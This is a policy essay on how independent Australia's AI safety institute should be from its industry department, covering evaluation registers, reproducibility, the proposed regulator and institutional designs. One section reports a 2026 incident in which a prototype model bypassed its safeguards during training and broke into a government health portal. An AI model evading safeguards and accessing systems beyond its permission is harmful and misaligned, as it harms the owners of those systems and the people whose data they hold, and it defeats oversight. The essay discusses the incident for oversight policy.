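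It is much harder to name a 2026 evaluation that British ministers would have wanted to hide. The institute's warnings about Mythos and Astra concerned American companies' products and supported the government's case for spending more on AI security. The findings may have been mildly inconvenient, because the government has commercial reasons to stay friendly with these companies, but they didn't suggest that a minister had made a mistake.

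The same is true of the American evaluations. The US government regarded DeepSeek as an adversary and welcomed findings about its weaknesses. Even the findings that favoured Chinese models, which didn't help Lutnick's message, revealed no failure by his department.

A serious flaw in a model that the civil service uses would be a harder test of the UK institute's independence, but none has yet come up in public. Until one does, the institute's record is stronger evidence of its independence from companies than from ministers.

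### Findings that nobody publishes

A more basic problem with judging an institute by its published work is that outsiders can't see what it has withheld. An institute that publishes 20 honest reports and suppresses ten alarming ones looks the same to them as one that has written only 20.

Withholding an adverse report affects outsiders differently from turning it into a clean one. Suppose officials in the worked example with the good test withhold half of the adverse findings. The published clean reports are as reliable as before, and a model with one still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. The 120 models with no report are far more likely than average to be dangerous, since 80 of them (67%) are.

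Outsiders can draw conclusions from an institute's silence only if they know that it tested the models. Otherwise, the silence could mean that it lacked time, staff or the company's permission. An institute could solve much of this problem with a public register of every evaluation it begins, listing the model, subject, start date and expected reporting date. If a report failed to appear, people would know which evaluation to ask about. Officials would have less reason to suppress a report because its absence would itself be a warning.

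Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason, so that disappointing results can't go unreported. A register of AI safety evaluations would need some exceptions, because naming an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, and naming a particular weapons test could help an attacker. The institute could give such an evaluation a number at the start and add the details later. It could also let a parliamentary committee see the full register in private.

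### Would the public trust a more independent institute?

There is little survey evidence on whether legal independence affects public trust in an AI safety institute. In its 2025 survey, the University of Queensland asked Australians about having an institute, but not about its legal form. Someone can want the government to test AI without having an opinion on whether a department or a statutory authority should do it.

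An experiment could answer the question fairly cheaply. Researchers could show several groups the same clean report, telling one group that it came from a branch of the industry department, another that it came from a statutory authority, and a third that it came from the company. They could then ask each group how safe the model seemed. Repeating this with an alarming report would show whether people treat good and bad news differently, as in the worked example.

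Even a clear result wouldn't show whether an institute deserves the public's trust. People may trust it because they like its name, or distrust it because they dislike the government. Public trust is still useful to an institute that wants people to follow its advice.

### How outsiders can check a result

The American and British evaluations include several practices that make results easier to check, so readers don't have to rely entirely on an institute's reputation. Any of the three institutes could adopt these practices without a change in the law.

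The most basic way to make an evaluation credible is to publish the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The US institute's GLM-5.2 report specifies the model version, the computer chips it ran on, which safeguards were switched off, and the exact wording of a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, which a less careful team might have published as a weakness of the model.

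An institute should also choose its tests before it sees the results. Otherwise it could run 30 benchmarks and report only the ten that support its minister. The US institute says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before evaluating V4 and didn't choose them by their results. Publishing a dated plan in advance would be more convincing, because readers could check this for themselves. The plan could still allow changes if the institute explained them. The two institutes ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and they warned that this made their estimate of its overall hacking ability less certain.

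Repeating a test can catch mistakes that a published method doesn't reveal. The US institute reproduced some of the results DeepSeek and Z.ai had reported for their own models, to make sure it was running the models correctly. It also helps that the US institute uses the UK institute's Inspect software, so a British team can follow much of what an American team did.

Small differences between assessments remain. In early July 2026, the US institute scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% (±0.9 points) on the browser-exploitation benchmark. Two weeks later, the US and UK institutes jointly scored it at 24% on the same benchmark and didn't explain the change. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but a bigger one on a more important test could change it.

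Private tests are the hardest to repeat, because publishing the questions would spoil them, but an institute can let a trusted outsider run them in confidence. If the UK institute ran PortBench on V4 and got a similar score, there would be less reason to share Brand and Lambert's doubts about the benchmark. The outsider would ideally come from a country or organisation that doesn't share the institute's interests, though governments are unlikely to give their hacking tests to a rival.

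Finally, readers need to know what the institute depended on. A report should state who paid for the work, who supplied the model and the computers, how long the testers had, whether the company or a minister saw a draft, and whether anyone had the right to delay or change publication. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, gives the model's hosting setup as a reason for running fewer tests, but doesn't explain who hosted it or on what terms, which would have taken only a few sentences.

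## Should the Australian institute be separated from its department?

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training, broke into an Australian government health statistics portal and reached a section holding private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The portal publishes figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September through a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The model did not reach sensitive personal data, as Mayger reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

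On 10 November the government responded by proposing an AI safety regulator. Officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments and stay in the industry department. A company could therefore face a penalty because of a test run by the same department that wants its investment. This makes the case for separation stronger than it was when the institute only gave advice. The best arrangement would probably be to give the institute a statutory head with a legal duty to publish, while a department continued to provide its payroll and offices, but this would achieve little without more testers.

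Separation would not have prevented the June breach. The model was still in training at OpenAI, and the institute was only just opening. Even if the institute had been as independent as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, it would have had no released model to test and no right to inspect the company. Requiring OpenAI to report incidents and to give the institute some access during training would have helped more than separation.

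### The proposed regulator

The government wants to write the new rules into law as part of its planned Australian AI Standards. According to Piper Alderman, frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have six duties:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
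- maintain and publish frameworks for safety and security
- respond when standards and rules change.

Companies that break the rules would face "significant penalties", but the government hasn't given amounts or said whether directors could be personally liable. It also hasn't said what counts as a frontier AI company or a serious risk, or what an evaluation would involve. Information Age reports that ministers expected to announce more details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them to parliament in 2027.

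The prime minister's department led a rapid review of the breach, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A favourable assessment from the institute could help a company argue that it had taken those steps. Companies would then have a stronger reason to press for one than they do now, when it brings them mainly good publicity.

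Richard Marles, the defence minister, said it was important to have an "independent assessment of AI models". He seems to have meant independent of the companies. The government used the word in a similar way in December 2025, when it promised in its National AI Plan that the institute would give regulators "independent advice" on whether companies were complying with the law (MLex, 2025). The institute is more independent of OpenAI than OpenAI's own testers are, but it isn't independent of ministers who want OpenAI to build in Australia.

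Ministers have been open about that aim. In the release that established the institute, the Australian Government listed "attracting investment" among the opportunities of AI. A minister quoted on Anthony Albanese's website about the AI standards spoke of "securing critical AI investments here". The government also wants companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give it more access to them and influence over them. That might well be true, but the industry department would then be trying to attract some of the companies that its own branch had to assess.

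### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The OpenAI breach became public a few weeks later. In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Each of the government's six duties reflects a recommendation in the letter.

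The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed in late November with 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The summary in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) gives no figure for the money and mentions no change to the institute's legal form. None of the recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

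The report's most ambitious idea is for evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Such an evaluator could see problems that a test of a finished model would miss. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI in June might have noticed the breach in the training records and told the Australian government within days. But someone who spends months beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. The institute could reduce that risk by moving evaluators between companies every year.

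For models trained offshore, the committee suggests that companies could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Australia has no frontier models of its own, so at first this route could cover nearly every model the law applied to.

Using foreign institutes' assessments would save much duplicated work, and Australia's agreement with the UK institute provides a starting point. But it would expose Australia to pressure on foreign testers. If officials in Washington stopped the US institute from reporting a flaw, a law protecting the Australian institute would make no difference. The regulator could accept a foreign assessment only if it came with the method, the records of the test runs and a statement of who had the right to change or delay the assessment.

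### Keeping the institute as a branch

The simplest design is to leave the institute in the department and publish a charter for it, with rules for choosing tests, handling conflicts of interest and releasing reports. The department could do this within weeks, and almost all of the institute's small budget could still go to its work. The UK institute has published findings that annoyed powerful companies, even though it is a directorate without legal protection.

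However, the department could rewrite the charter at any time, and a charter can't give the Australian institute the reputation or the direct route to the prime minister that the UK institute has.

Being a branch of the department could also affect whether penalties based on the institute's tests survive a court challenge. An Australian regulator that wants a civil penalty usually has to persuade a court to impose it. If parliament follows this pattern for AI, the institute's assessment will be evidence and its testers may be witnesses. The company can hire its own experts, ask for the records of every run and question the testers about, say, why they gave the model ten attempts at a task instead of a hundred. The judge will want to know whether the testers have the training and experience to give an expert opinion. Their employer's interest in the industry wouldn't normally disqualify them,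 but it might lead the judge to give their opinion less weight.

A company fighting a penalty in court would gain little by citing the department's work to promote investment, because that work makes the institute more likely to be too lenient. A stronger argument would be that the department favoured a rival. OpenAI, for instance, could point to the partnerships that the industry minister signed with Anthropic and Microsoft, although both documents rule out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions.

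The argument for separation would be stronger if the institute also helped to decide whom to punish. In *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), the High Court of Australia overturned a council's decision to destroy a dog because an officer who had helped to prosecute the owner also sat on the panel that considered whether to destroy it. The owner didn't have to prove that the officer was biased, only that a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect it. The institute should therefore supply evidence and leave decisions about penalties to the regulator. Nobody who has negotiated a partnership with an AI company should work on an assessment of that company or its rivals.

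With those precautions, a penalty based on a competent test by a branch could probably survive a court challenge, though no Australian court has decided such a case. The bigger danger is that an overly lenient assessment will never reach court. A company can appeal against an assessment that is too harsh, but it has no reason to challenge one that is too lenient, and the people whom the model might harm may never learn of the problem. Courts therefore offer little protection against the kind of bias that an industry department is most likely to have.

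### A statutory office or authority

Parliament could instead give the institute's head a statutory office, with a fixed term, limited grounds for removal and a duty to publish. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which deals with nuclear and chemical weapons, already has a similar arrangement. It is part of the foreign affairs department, but its head holds a statutory office. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* explains that the office also researches new verification methods with universities and government scientists, so it combines legal duties with technical work.

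The article also argues that Australia could credibly help check international AI agreements because it has no frontier companies of its own to favour. This is partly right, but a country can also favour a foreign company whose data centres it wants, and OpenAI is already involved in building a very large one on the edge of Sydney. Australia would be a more convincing neutral tester if its testers didn't answer to the department responsible for attracting such projects.

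The government is already writing legislation for the regulator, which must set out who may examine a company's model and what they may do with the results. Adding protections for the institute's head would take more work, but far less than starting a separate bill. The time needed to pass an act is normally a good reason to avoid a statutory body, but it is a weaker reason here.

Cost is a better objection, at least to a fully separate authority. If the authority needed six more people for accounts, recruitment, legal advice and security, they would cost about A$1.2 million a year at the salaries and overheads assumed earlier for the institute's staff. That is as much as four of the institute's few technical specialists cost. A statutory office inside a department could avoid most of this expense.

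The office could sit in the prime minister's department instead of the industry department. The prime minister's department has fewer direct ties to AI investors and led the review of the breach, but it is closer to the government's political interests. In either department, the office holder should be able to choose the staff and decide when to send them back, so that testers on loan would have less reason to worry about pleasing their home department.

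### Joining the new regulator

If the regulator tested models itself, the people who found a fault could start enforcing the law immediately. The regulator would have the power to demand access to models, and the government wouldn't have to recruit two sets of specialists. A separate regulator will need some technical staff anyway, because its officials must be able to tell a strong assessment from a weak one. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) similarly told the UK's AI minister that strengthening regulators' statistical skills would be critical to public confidence in AI.

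The European Union has combined testing with enforcement. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. The office also helps to promote AI in Europe, so combining testing with enforcement doesn't by itself end the conflict with promotion.

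If the institute joined the regulator, companies would probably be less candid with it. An engineer helping an advisory institute might mention that a safeguard fails in Vietnamese. If the same remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would tell the engineer to answer only the questions asked.

Accident investigators have faced the same problem. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is separate from the aviation safety regulator, and its governing act generally keeps its reports out of civil and criminal trials, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. The AI institute can't copy that rule for its assessments, because a regulator seeking a penalty in court couldn't then use them as evidence.

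The parliamentary committee wants to extend limited-use protections, which would partly solve the problem. These protections would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The rapid review separately recommended exploring such protections. The government has accepted that recommendation, though its November announcement didn't mention the protections.

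The institute could apply the same idea to testing by keeping voluntary research separate from compulsory assessments. A company would know which kind of test it was helping with. The regulator couldn't use comments made by the company's engineers during voluntary research as evidence, but if they revealed a serious danger, it could order a new assessment and use its results. A company might disclose every fault during research in the hope of immunity, so the law would have to make clear that the company can still be held liable for a fault it has disclosed, even though the disclosure itself can't be used as evidence.

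The candour argument also has limits. OpenAI did not report a June breach until September under largely voluntary arrangements, so leaving companies to their own judgement hasn't made them reliably open. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. A clear duty to report incidents by a short deadline would probably produce more information than goodwill. Goodwill matters more in testing, where outsiders may not know what to ask for.

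On balance, the institute should work closely with the regulator but not become part of it. The House of Commons committee wants the same for the UK institute, the Society for Computers and Law reports. The regulator would have urgent cases and court deadlines, and a small research team in the same organisation could easily spend its whole year on them.

### Moving the testing to a research body

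Some countries have given much of the work to research organisations. Singapore chose a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The same year, South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Canada runs its institute from its industry department but conducts much of the research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity.

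Australia could do something similar with CSIRO or a university. Researchers expect to publish, and a university can often hire a foreign specialist more easily than a department can. A research body may also attract people who would rather spend years on one difficult problem than write briefings for ministers.

A research host would still need money, and the government could decline to renew its contract after an unwelcome report. It might also depend on national computing facilities whose future is uncertain. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* warns that the main government programme for research infrastructure faces a "funding cliff" in 2028. If AI companies filled the gap, the institute would depend on them instead of on ministers.

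A university laboratory full of visitors and students is also a poor place to test securely whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen. The university could build a secure area and arrange clearances, as some do for defence research, but this would remove some of the openness that made it attractive. Research bodies seem better suited to developing new tests than to running assessments that might lead to a penalty.

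### The designs on the six-point checklist

The table compares the four designs, taking the cheaper version of statutory independence, an office inside a department.

| Question | Branch with a charter | Statutory office | Part of the regulator | Research body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | The department can promise a fixed term | An act can fix the term and the grounds for removal | Depends on the regulator's act, which may protect only the regulator's own head | The host appoints |
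| Budget | The department decides | The host department decides, unless parliament provides separate money | Testing competes with enforcement | A grant or contract, which the government can end |
| Staff | The department hires | Usually on loan from the host; an act can let the head choose | The regulator hires | The host hires, with more freedom over pay but more trouble over clearances |
| Choice of work | Published rules, which the department can change | The head, if the act says so | The regulator's cases probably come first | The contract sets some of it; researchers choose the rest |
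| Publication | A published deadline, which the department can change | An act can require it | Reports may have to wait for court cases | A strong custom, subject to the contract and to secrecy |
| Power to obtain access | Through the regulator | An act can give it directly | The regulator's own powers | Through the regulator |

A statutory office is the best option for protecting the independence of the institute's head, its choice of work and its freedom to publish, which are the areas where the Australian institute is now weakest. It has no particular advantage in protecting the budget, so the act that creates the office should also require the government to publish and explain any budget cut.

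### Who would do the testing?

After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to test models and investigate incidents. "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?" its chief executive added. The society wants the government to set clear capability requirements for these staff. It has an interest in rules that favour qualified professionals, and it publishes Information Age, which reported the remarks. But the question is a good one, and the government hadn't answered it by early December.

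The committee's proposal for embedded evaluators would take ten people if it placed two at each of five companies. If the Australian institute has 16 technical specialists, that would leave six for everything else, including checking foreign tests and advising the regulator. The ten would also be the hardest to replace, because they would need security clearances, enough experience to understand what they saw, and a willingness to live near the companies' offices, mostly in California.

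A separate body without enough such people could be less credible than a capable branch. Suppose an independent authority had a protected head and a legal duty to publish, but only three testers. It might truthfully report finding no serious hacking ability in a new model, when a better team would have found it in an afternoon. The authority's legal protection could make this worse by persuading readers to trust the result. In the earlier worked example, using a poor test reduced the reliability of clean reports more than having officials change half of the bad results.

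The government could set a minimum number of qualified people for each kind of assessment and require the institute to publish whether it met that minimum. An assessment might need at least two specialists who had done similar tests before and one outsider to check the results. If the institute couldn't find them, it would have to state in its report that it hadn't assessed the danger. Ministers would probably dislike such an admission, which might encourage them to fund the staff and reviewers needed.

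### Protections that need no new law

The government could make the institute more independent while the bill is still being written, starting with a publication deadline such as the 60 days suggested earlier. The company could correct errors and the minister could receive a copy five days before release, but neither could change the conclusions. If publishing would help an attacker, the institute could delay the details and release a short statement with the reason and a new date.

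A written rule would also protect honest officials from suspicion. In October, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the parliamentary committee's letter, and one senator's concern about interference. The accusation isn't proof, but if a committee of parliament can attract one, a branch of a department will too. An official who has followed a published procedure can at least show who saw a draft and when.

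The department could also appoint the next head of the institute for a fixed term of, say, five years. Australia's Public Service Act bars ministers from directing a department's secretary on decisions about individual staff. The industry minister therefore can't order the secretary to move the general manager to another job, but the secretary can still decide to do it. A published promise to give reasons for any such move would make a quiet removal harder, though a court probably wouldn't enforce the promise.

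An external scientific board would be the most useful of these protections because its members could speak when officials couldn't. Five or six specialists from universities and foreign institutes could review the testing plan each year, read unpublished reports in confidence and publish their opinion of the institute's work. They would need enough access to notice if a project disappeared, and they should not receive funding from the companies whose models the institute tests. The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert its AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. The Australian Government abandoned its plan for a permanent AI advisory body, but a board with this narrower job would be cheaper and have a clearer purpose.

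Finally, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources could separate the institute's testers from its investment work. The testers would keep separate files, take no part in negotiating partnerships and report to a senior official who wasn't responsible for attracting AI companies. The department could make all of these changes before the 2027 bill reaches parliament. Members could then see which rules had worked and write those into the act so that a later minister couldn't drop them.
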